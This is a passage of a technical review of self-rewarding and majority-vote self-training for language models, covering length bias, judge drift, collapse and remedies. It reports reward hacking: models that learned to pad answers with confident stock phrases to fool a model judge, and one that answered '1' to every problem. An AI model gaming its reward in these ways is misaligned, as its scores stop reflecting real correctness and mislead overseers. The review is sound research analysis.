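A frozen judge keeps its mistakes, like the frozen teacher of an image classifier. Reinforcement learning then favours answers that the judge overrates, much as the maximum in Q-learning picks overrated actions. After too much training, the models responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies.

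Bai and colleagues suggested updating the preference model with new AI feedback as the language model changes. The preference model would then be trained on the kind of answers it has to score, but it would also depend on the language model it is used to train.

### A judge that changes with the model

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both writer and judge. They started from Llama 2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, and trained it on human examples of good answers and on examples of judging. Each round of self-rewarding then went as follows:

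1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times and averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. If the scores are equal, the program drops the prompt.
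5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model both writes and judges in the next round.

The first of the paper's three iterations is the model trained only on the starting examples, so there were two rounds of self-rewarding. The win rate below is the share of the 805 prompts in the AlpacaEval 2 test for which GPT-4 rated the model's answer above GPT-4 Turbo's. Agreement is the share of answer pairs that the model ranked in the same order as people did.

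| Iteration | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Mean answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model seemed to get better at both following instructions and judging answers. Yuan and colleagues think its judging improved because judging is itself a form of instruction following. The evidence for better judging is weak, though. With only 541 test examples, the sampling error in each agreement figure is probably between one and two percentage points, about as large as the gain from each round. Another measure, how often people also ranked the model's top-scored answers highest, rose from 41.5 to 44.3 per cent and then fell to 43.2.

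This loop also had more outside signals than its name suggests:

- People had written the 3,200 question-and-answer examples used at the start.
- The 1,630 judging examples contained scores that a model wrote, but Yuan and colleagues kept only those that ranked the answers as people had.
- The fixed prompt writer was Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on a large number of human preferences.
- Another company's model, Claude 2, compared successive versions during training to decide which one to keep.

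The judging examples raised the judge's agreement with human rankings from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent, while the two later rounds of self-rewarding together added 3 points.

### Better answers or longer ones?

The average length of answers more than doubled between the first and third iterations. Language-model judges tend to prefer long answers, and GPT-4, which was used to determine the win rates, may share this bias with the model being trained. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They also compared answers to 50 prompts by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's. However, the sample was small, and length could have swayed them too.

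Tests with fixed correct answers showed no comparable improvement. Between the first and third iterations, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent on grade-school mathematics and from 35.5 to 31.9 per cent on factual questions. Self-rewarding may have taught the model to present what it knew more fully without making its answers more accurate.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the procedure with the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct. They also reported a length-controlled win rate, which is adjusted to remove the estimated effect of answer length.

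| Rounds of self-rewarding | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The model drifted after the first round, as its raw win rate kept rising while its length-controlled rate fell almost back to where it began. If the judge slightly prefers the longer of two equally good answers, each round makes the model's answers longer, and in the next round the judge again prefers the longest of those.

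The judge in this experiment was also poor, choosing the better answer only about 60 per cent of the time on a standard test of judging. A judge built on the weaker base version of Mistral scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. A 70-billion-parameter model may well judge better, so the result does not refute Yuan and colleagues' findings, but it suggests that self-rewarding needs a competent judge to begin with.

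Zhou and colleagues improved the results by also checking the model's explicit judgements against its implicit reward. This reward, which any model trained with DPO has, measures how much more likely the model is to produce an answer than a reference model is. The two disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as they would by chance. Training them to agree, and using only the pairs on which they did, raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.1 to 35.0 per cent over three rounds.

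*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler remedy. The program picks the shortest of the answers with nearly the top score as the winner, and the longest of those near the bottom as the loser. With this rule, four rounds of self-rewarding raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 25.5 to 35.5 per cent, while the answers grew by only 3 per cent. GPT-4 was still the final judge, but length can hardly explain this improvement.

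### Training the judge on its own verdicts

Self-rewarding trains the model to write better answers, but any improvement in its judging is incidental. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds a third role, the meta-judge. The model scores an answer several times, compares its written judgements in pairs, and is trained on the ones it rates higher. This raised the length-controlled win rate further, to 39.4 per cent.

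The judging soon became biased towards high scores. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher one 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. The judge's average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but not lastingly. The researchers trained the judge in only two of the four rounds and trained the writer alone in the other two.

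As scores rise towards the maximum of 5, good and mediocre answers become hard to tell apart because both score close to 5. Without that ceiling, a uniform increase would be harmless, because DPO uses only the order of the answers. The judge that Li, Sun and Deng retrained drifted the other way, towards rejecting nearly everything.

Some judges have improved by learning from their own verdicts. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the judge compare the same two answers eight times, then combines the majority verdict with the labels that pair received in earlier rounds. The older labels slow down any change, much as a slowly updated copy of a network does in reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on five tests of judging rose from 70.9 to 73.5 per cent, compared with 72.5 for training on human labels and 71.7 for a majority vote without the older labels. But training made only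 four passes through the data, so a slow drift could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A guarantee of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. In their theory, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, so there is no separate act of judging. Each update maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. If the strength of the penalty is λ, the exact solution is

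p(next) ∝ p(now)^(1 + 1/λ)

so each probability is raised to a power above 1, and all of them are then rescaled to add up to 1. At λ = 1, the update squares them. Suppose a model is unsure about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Melbourne | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

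The ranking of the answers never changes, so the answer that starts out most probable ends up with almost all the probability. The log-odds between any two answers follow the one-number map with s = 0 and b = 2, which diverges, although the probabilities cannot exceed 1.

Real updates use a limited number of samples, so they only approximate this rule. Fu and colleagues' theorem limits how often the final model is still unsure, meaning that its own most likely answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the share of such prompts is at most

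1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

n is the number of training pairs in each round, and T is the number of rounds. κ is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability the starting model gives its top answer, so κ is large when that model is unsure. Across all prompts and rounds, c is the lowest probability of the top answer, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up.

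The term with κ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 pairs and c = 0.01, for example, each extra round divides it by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that a bad start eventually stops affecting the model.

This conclusion is too strong in two respects. By definition, c also covers the starting model, so κ can't be larger than 1/c. The term that fades is therefore never larger than the one that stays, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound, however many there are. More importantly, the theorem concerns the model's own preferred answer, whether or not it is correct. The model that settles on Sydney satisfies the guarantee as well as one that settles on Canberra. The initial lack of confidence fades with extra rounds, but the model can keep its initial favourite.

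Greater confidence still improves accuracy when the model's most likely answer is correct. If the model had initially given Canberra a probability of 0.50, its share of correct answers would have risen from 50 to 98 per cent in three rounds, without the model learning anything new about Australia.

Yuan and colleagues' model wrote out an assessment before giving a score, so the theorem does not describe their system. A separate assessment can use knowledge that had no effect on the answer. For example, a model may make a mistake in a long calculation and notice it when checking the result.

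### Collapse, and repair with a few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this kind of checking on grade-school mathematics. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, generated six solutions to each problem. It then took each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" as input, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Training raised the probability of solutions whose reward was above the average of the six.

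Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90, almost exactly as it did in a model rewarded for matching the true answers. Some of this gain may have come from learning the required answer format. A judge that changed with the model did about as well as a copy frozen at the start.

When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. The solutions became formulaic and less and less related to the problem. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The judge apparently tended to accept confident statements, and the model learned to make them.

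Freezing the judge does not reliably prevent this decline, since accuracy also peaked and then fell when two other models, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, served as frozen judges. Rentschler and Roberts also tried averaging the rewards from the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrases that most of the judges rewarded. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) also lists shared biases among the unsolved problems of using models to check other models' judgements.

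Giving the judge a few correct answers made a large difference to accuracy. For a random share of the problems, Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer before asking whether the solution was right. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run when they did this for 10 per cent of the problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1 per cent.

The logarithm in the reward may help to explain why so few were enough. Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 for right solutions and 0.95 for wrong solutions that contain a stock phrase. The wrong solutions then get 0.054 more reward. On a problem where the judge has the true answer, it might give "Yes" a probability of only 0.001 for the wrong solution, which lowers the reward by 6.8. If this happens on 1 per cent of problems, it lowers the average reward by 0.068, while the gain on the other problems raises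 it by 0.053, so using the phrase reduces the reward overall. If the reward were the plain probability, using the phrase would increase it overall, because the gain would be about 0.050 and the loss only 0.009.

The model could not exploit the difference between the two kinds of problem because only the judge saw the true answers. Checking was also easy because each answer was a single number. An essay or a piece of advice may have no true answer to show the judge, and developers need model judges most for such tasks. Stopping training early could also have prevented the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires some problems with known answers too.

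### Judges that favour their own writing

Language-model judges often rate their own answers above those of other models, a bias that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that researchers therefore use tasks with checkable answers or adjust for quality in another way. The bias can also extend to other models from the same family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every judge of image captions in the main test showed some self-preference, though GPT-4o showed relatively little.

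A model may prefer its own answers because it finds their style more predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing answers that were about equally predictable to the judge. For the most predictable answers, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was still 1.48 in a programming test but only 1.03 in a medical one. Self-preference was stronger when the judge recognised an answer as its own.

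If the judge in Yuan and colleagues' loop scored all its own writing half a point too high, the best and worst answers would stay the same, because all four come from the same model. The bias matters if the judge also compares answers from people or other models. It also matters if the judge scores its most typical answers higher, because the loop then strengthens what the model already tends to write, as in Fu and colleagues' theory.

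There is little evidence on whether repeated rounds amplify self-preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier work in which the bias grew as models revised their own answers. Revision makes text more fluent but does not change the model's weights, so a loop that retrains the model could behave differently. In the meta-judging experiment, retraining amplified the preferences for high scores and for whichever judgement came first, but neither is a preference for the model's own writing.

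### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A judge can reject an answer only for something it can detect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that models can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells a teacher model to love cats and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers. A student model trained on these lists then names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before.

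If this happened in a self-rewarding loop, an odd preference could pass from round to round without appearing in any answer that the judge reads. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They studied LoRA, a form of training that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction, whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the rate at which the student named the wolf rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent at rank 32, but was only 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

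The rate also depended on the wording around the task. At rank 32, it was only 12.9 per cent when the model's standard opening instruction was present in training but missing from the test. With a different instruction, used in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9 per cent at rank 8.

The effect may not be an artefact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's commercial service, though OpenAI has not published how that service trains models. All these experiments covered a single step from teacher to student, so they do not show whether a trait would grow or fade over many rounds.

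## Language models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer

Many mathematics problems have one short answer, so a program can tell whether two solutions agree without a judge to read them. If a language model writes 32 solutions and 20 of them end in the same number, that number is often correct. Two methods from 2025 use this vote as a training target. Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the problems of a test without showing it the answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, developed Self-Rewarded Training, which applies the same idea to larger collections of problems. Both methods repeat these steps:

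1. The current model writes many solutions to each problem in a batch. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems and 32 solutions to each.
2. The program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely, and the updated model writes the next solutions.

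The vote can be much more accurate than a single answer because wrong answers often differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40 per cent of the time and each of twelve wrong answers 5 per cent of the time. A single solution is usually wrong, but the correct answer wins almost every vote among 32 solutions. Training then moves the model towards labels that are more accurate than its typical answer. Once all 32 solutions agree, every reward equals the average and the problem no longer affects the update.

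### How the majority takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what an ideal update does to one problem. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.) Let p be the share of the model's solutions that end in the majority answer, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The update that maximises the average reward minus this penalty multiplies the probability of every majority solution by k = exp(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

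p(next) = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

At β = 1, k is e, or about 2.72. Suppose a problem starts with three answers, at 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

| Round | Share of the majority answer | Share of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The rewards are the same whether or not the majority answer is right, but accuracy on this problem rises from 40 to 93 per cent if it is right and falls from 30 to 3 per cent if one of the other answers is right.

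Each update adds 1/β to the log-odds of the majority answer, so the log-odds follow the one-number map with b = 1 and a constant push. The push resembles an outside signal because its size doesn't depend on the model, but the model's own majority vote determines which answer receives it.

He and colleagues state a theorem in which the majority answer's share converges to 1, with the remainder eventually shrinking by a factor of k per round. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises every round. In real training, each update goes only part of the way to the ideal one. The assumptions then don't guarantee this speed, because the share can rise every round and still level off below 1.

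The penalty in this formula slows the majority answer's rise but can't stop it, because the reference model changes every round. If the penalty were measured against the original model instead, with the same β and the same majority, the share would go from 0.40 to 0.64 and stay there. In practice such penalties tend to be very weak. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which makes k equal to e to the power of 1,000, so under the formula the majority answer's share can still rise to almost 1.

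### Rising accuracy, then one answer for everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on problems from two American school competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. At its best, Self-Rewarded Training roughly doubled the model's accuracy with each training set. With 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, or 919 older AIME problems, it did about as well as training on the true answers.

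The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems, mostly from a website for competition training. Accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at three quarters of the level eventually reached with true answers, and then fell. At 16 problems per update, the peak came roughly halfway through the first pass, so repeating problems cannot have caused the decline.

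By update 1,200, the model answered 1 to every problem, along with some meaningless text. Its whole response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed answer 1. The reward had jumped just as accuracy collapsed, because 32 solutions with the same answer agree perfectly.

This outcome is possible because all the problems share one set of weights, and a stock answer earns the full reward on every problem, including those the model finds hard. The formula for a single problem doesn't predict it, since under that formula each problem would keep its own initial majority answer, and few of those would be 1. The stock answer is a degenerate solution, much like the constant output that earns a perfect score in learning image representations. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, saw the same kind of coupling when they trained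 a small model on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and most of the questions settled on the same letter.

Shafayat and colleagues think that difficult problems speed up the collapse because a stock answer to them is easier to learn than a real solution. Their results fit this explanation, since accuracy also collapsed on the easier MATH problems, but only after more than two passes.

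### Other rewards for confidence

Majority voting is one of several ways to reward a model for confidence in its answers. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five such rewards and tuned the settings for each.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | matching the most common answer | gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | next-word probabilities far from equal | gradual decline |
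| Token-level entropy | little uncertainty about each next word | repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | a high average log-probability per word | repetition |
| Probability | a high product of the words' probabilities | very short answers |

The formulas explain the last three failures. If ten words each have a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35, while for a hundred such words it is about 0.00003, so a reward based on the product favours short solutions. Averaging the log-probabilities removes this bias, but padding can raise the average. If a solution has 50 words with an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 450 words of a repeated phrase at −0.01 each raises the average to −0.06. Votes avoid both problems because they depend only on the final answer.

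He and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of solutions and the penalty for diverging from the original model. These settings affected when accuracy fell, but it eventually fell under nearly all of them. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or about four passes through the data.

The starting model matters at least as much. With the majority reward, Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 updates and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. For a Qwen model of similar size already trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, the share of correct rewards stayed above 80 per cent throughout.

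Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose the time to collapse as a test for choosing which model to train, since it needs less than a fifth as much generated text as training them all. They define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards are correct, so the test requires true answers, although they describe it as needing none.

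### How wrong labels can help on other problems

To see whether training corrects mistakes or only strengthens existing preferences, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each. They used the average log-probability as the reward instead of a vote. In 22 cases the model's most likely solution stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. Of the other three, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the sampled solution with the highest reward had usually been correct even though the model's default solution was not.

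Yet training on wrong answers could improve accuracy on other problems. He and colleagues picked six problems for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong and trained a model on each separately. The model's answers to two problems outside the six then changed from wrong to right. This was a favourable test, because these were the same two problems on which the model had improved when it trained on them directly.

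A broader experiment supports the result. He and colleagues chose 32 DAPO problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong and trained a model on the majority answers. After 100 updates, none of those answers was correct, but accuracy on AIME and AMC problems had still improved.

A likely reason is that training on one problem can also make the model give its most common answer to each of the other problems more often. As in the example of Australia's capital, this raises accuracy where that answer is correct and lowers it where it is wrong. Average accuracy therefore improves if the most common answer is correct on enough of the other problems.

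Rewarded solutions must also end in an answer that the program can read, so the model may learn the expected format even from wrong labels. Some reported gains are hard to explain without this. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen-3-4B went from 0 to 36 per cent on the 2024 AIME with plain voting. A model that could solve none of the problems would have had no correct majorities to learn from, so Qwen-3-4B could probably already solve many of them but failed to produce a finished, readable answer.

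### Small sets of problems

The harm from wrong labels also depends on how many problems the model trains on. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, using 600 updates of 32 problems each in every run. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and led to reward hacking with 512 or more. For 32, 128 and 512 problems, each outcome held across three random seeds.

The model saw every problem in the smallest set 600 times. That much repetition would normally cause overfitting, but here it seems to have protected the model. The votes soon became unanimous, so the rewards stopped changing the weights before the model could learn to give the same stock answer to many problems. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the solutions disagree, so the weights keep changing. After 600 updates, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original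 as the one trained on 32.

This favours test-time reinforcement learning, since tests are often short. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of an AMC test, accuracy rose and stayed up on both that test and AIME problems. But a small problem set does not guarantee stability. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five models on each of six tests, which had between 30 and 1,351 problems. An entropy reward led to collapse in 11 of the 30 combinations, including some with 30 or 83 problems, and the majority reward did so in three. These counts leave out some severe declines, such as a fall from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent for one model trained with majority votes.

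### Voting noise and wrong majorities

A pseudo-label can be wrong because the sample was unlucky or because the model itself favours a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues separate these errors for problems with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the answer that the model gives most often in the long run is wrong, and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that a vote among a limited number of samples picks the model's less common answer. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

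U = B + (1 − 2B)V

When B = 0, this equals V, so an unlucky vote is the only source of error. When B = 1, it equals 1 − V, so the label is right only when the vote is unlucky. More samples reduce V in both cases, with opposite effects on the label:

| Samples in the vote | Label correct if the model is right 60% of the time | Label correct if the model is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
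| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In an experiment on AMC problems, raising the number of samples from 16 to 64 made both the labels and the model's accuracy steadier, as the theory predicts for voting noise. But more samples can't correct the label when the model's most likely answer is wrong, and neither can measuring how strongly the samples agree. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 2025 AIME, almost all its pseudo-labels were wrong throughout, yet the share of samples that agreed with them rose to almost 100 per cent. Accuracy fell to zero from an already low 0.8 per cent.

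Wang and colleagues designed a method to deal with voting noise. It makes more cautious updates when the vote is split, and it stores solutions from unanimous votes and reuses them if a later vote disagrees. It matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of the 30 combinations. It still collapsed in two combinations, both with models that initially solved less than 1 per cent of the 2025 AIME, where nearly every majority answer must have been wrong.

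### How much exploration prevents concentration

Even when accuracy is rising, a model that concentrates on one answer may stop producing a correct answer that once appeared in 30 per cent of its solutions, and then no later check can find it. Developers therefore add exploration terms to the reward or loss to keep the model's answers varied.

Hwang and Hwang calculated how strong this term must be for a single problem. In their simplest case, a solution's reward is the probability that another solution agrees with it, and exploration pulls all n answers towards equal probability with strength c. This creates three regimes. With ten answers, the boundaries are 1/n = 0.10 and n/(4(n − 1)) = 0.28:

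- When c is below 0.10, one answer always ends up dominant.
- Between 0.10 and 0.28, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.
- Above 0.28, all ten answers become equally likely.

Suppose, for example, that c = 0.2, one answer leads, and the other nine are equally likely. The leader grows to 76.5 per cent if it starts above 23.5 per cent, but shrinks to 10 per cent, level with the others, if it starts below that. Exploration is therefore more effective early in training, before any answer has a large lead. But a pull strong enough to always prevent concentration also erases all the model's information about which answer was more likely.

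A bonus for rare answers can keep the answers varied without making them all equal. If N of the G solutions to a problem share an answer, each of them receives an extra c × log(G/N). Suppose seven of eight solutions agree. At c = 0.45, each of the seven earns 1.06 and the odd one out earns 0.94, so the majority grows. At c = 0.6 they earn 1.08 and 1.25, so the rare answer gains instead. In general, with G − 1 solutions against one, the bonus outweighs the vote when

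c > 1/log(G − 1)

The threshold is 0.51 for groups of 8 and 0.24 for groups of 64.

The size of the bonus needed also depends on where the program adds it. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. For a vote of seven against one, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division widens the reward gap between agreeing and disagreeing from 1 to 3. A bonus added before the division grows by the same factor, but one added afterwards has to be about three times as large, 1.55 instead of 0.51. If the answers are still varied at the start, 1.38 is enough.

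Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half. After 200 updates without a bonus, the model's answers had concentrated on one answer for between 66 and 79 per cent of the tracked problems. With a bonus of 0.6 added before the division, this happened for at most 2 per cent. The same bonus added after the division made no clear difference. In further runs, the threshold fell between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one added after, as predicted.

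The bonus improved some measures and worsened others:

| | Majority reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A single solution is correct (pass@1) | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 is correct (pass@32) | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate reward model picks a correct one from 32 | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus would be worth having for someone with a reliable way to check 32 answers, but not for someone who wants only one answer. The reward model was not that reliable. Both kinds of training lowered accuracy when the reward model chose the answer, and the best result, 60.3 per cent correct, came from the untrained model's solutions.

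### Why variety does not correct the majority

The bonus depends on how often an answer appears, not on whether it is correct. Hwang and Hwang proved that, for a single problem with exact updates, any rule that treats all answers alike keeps them in the same order of probability. For a less likely answer to overtake a more likely one, the two would first have to become equally likely. The rule would then treat them identically, so they would stay equal.

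Exploration can thus keep a correct minority answer at 20 per cent instead of 1 per cent, but it can't make it the majority answer. Real training doesn't follow this rule strictly because of sampling noise and shared weights, and the majority answer did switch to a different letter on some of the multiple-choice questions. But the reward doesn't make such a switch more likely to be towards the right answer.

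Raising the sampling temperature, another common way to vary the answers, has even less effect in this model. It changes how fast the answers concentrate but not whether they do.

### Remedies that use the model's own signals

The model's accuracy improves before it collapses, so the easiest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same point on all their tests, so correct answers to 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, about 170, were enough to choose when to stop.

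Another experiment used majority votes collected once from the original model, before training began. These labels are fixed, like those from a frozen teacher in image classification, so their errors remain but training adds no new ones. This made training much more stable, and the model reached about the same accuracy as Self-Rewarded Training at its best.

Another approach is to leave out the hardest problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the third of DAPO problems where its answers agreed most, training stayed stable for three passes, and the model became as accurate as one trained with true answers on the full set. Those three passes take only as many updates as one pass through the full set, however, and the researchers note that collapse could still occur later.

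Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, made collapse harder by taking the labels from somewhere other than the current answers to the same question. In one version, the majority answer to a reworded question serves as the label for the original, and the other way round. In another, a slowly updated copy of the model casts the votes, as in the image methods. Results for Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on MATH problems, were as follows:

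| Labels or reward | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 20.9% |
| Own majority | 79.8% | 49.1% |
| Low entropy | 80.2% | 49.5% |
| Reworded questions | 81.2% | 51.2% |
| Slowly updated copy | 80.8% | 53.5% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 54.2% |

Rewording a question can expose an answer that depends on how the question happens to be phrased. But if the model misunderstands the mathematics, it will probably give the same wrong answer to both versions. The slowly updated copy delays the spread of an error but eventually learns it too.

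A model's confidence can also contain information that a simple vote doesn't use. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCOPE, a method that gives more weight to solutions whose steps the model generated with high confidence. Two high-confidence solutions can then outvote three low-confidence ones. SCOPE also assigns separate labels to different groups of solutions to keep the answers varied. With Qwen3-8B it scored 52.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.1 for plain voting, but Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with it on MATH-500. Weighting by confidence can favour a correct minority answer over a wrong majority only if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If the opposite is true, the weighting strengthens the confirmation bias known from image classifiers.

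### Checking answers by running code

Liao and colleagues supplemented the vote with outside evidence. A second language model reads each solution and turns its calculations into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets five votes instead of one. Suppose twelve solutions end in a wrong answer that fails the check, and four end in the right answer, of which three pass. Because solutions that pass count for more, the right answer wins by 16 votes to 12, whereas it would lose by 12 to 4 if every solution had one vote.

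The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on three mathematics tests and another small Qwen model on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. For the puzzles, the checking model translated each solution into logical constraints, and a solver tested whether the constraints were consistent.

| | Before training | Plain vote | Checked vote |
|---|---|---|---|
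| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| Logic puzzles | 52.1% | 48.6% | 78.5% |

Checked votes did better than plain votes in all 15 comparisons across five models and the three mathematics tests, although many of the differences were small. They did not need more computation. With 16 solutions per problem, checked votes scored 20.0 per cent on the AIME and used 60 per cent less generated text than plain votes with 64 solutions, including the checking model's text.

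Part of the improvement comes from having another model check the solutions. On the AIME, a checking model that couldn't run code raised the score from 15.8 to 18.3 per cent, and running the code added the remaining 2.5 points. The checking model could solve only 1.7 per cent of these problems itself. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B checked its own solutions with code, it scored 16.7 per cent. A second model is not always necessary, since Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-4B gained almost as much from checking themselves as from the separate checker.

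The check classified only about 73 per cent of solutions correctly, because the checking model often wrote poor code. Counting only the solutions that passed was therefore less reliable than giving them extra votes. An even smaller checker, with half a billion parameters, could make the labels less stable than plain voting. Running the code in Python also doesn't correct a misreading of the problem, so an error shared by the solution and the program can still pass.

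He and his colleagues expect rewards from compilers and proof checkers to work for longer than rewards based on confidence, because these programs stay equally reliable as the model improves. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that trained on millions of mathematical problems translated automatically into a formal language. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof even if the model has become sure of it. But if the translation is wrong, the checker can accept a valid proof of a statement different from the original problem.

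## Generative models trained on earlier models' output

A language model learns to predict the next word of its training text. If an earlier model wrote that text, the training target at each step is the word the earlier model chose. Image generators learn to imitate their training pictures, and classifiers learn to predict the labels in their training data, so both inherit whatever an earlier model contributed. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or variety "model collapse". Small copying errors are enough to cause it, whereas the collapse of models trained on their own majority vote requires a reward.

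### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

A Gaussian, or bell curve, is one of the simplest generative models. It has a mean and a variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. A program can fit a Gaussian to n measurements, draw n new numbers from the fitted curve, discard the measurements and fit another Gaussian to the new numbers.

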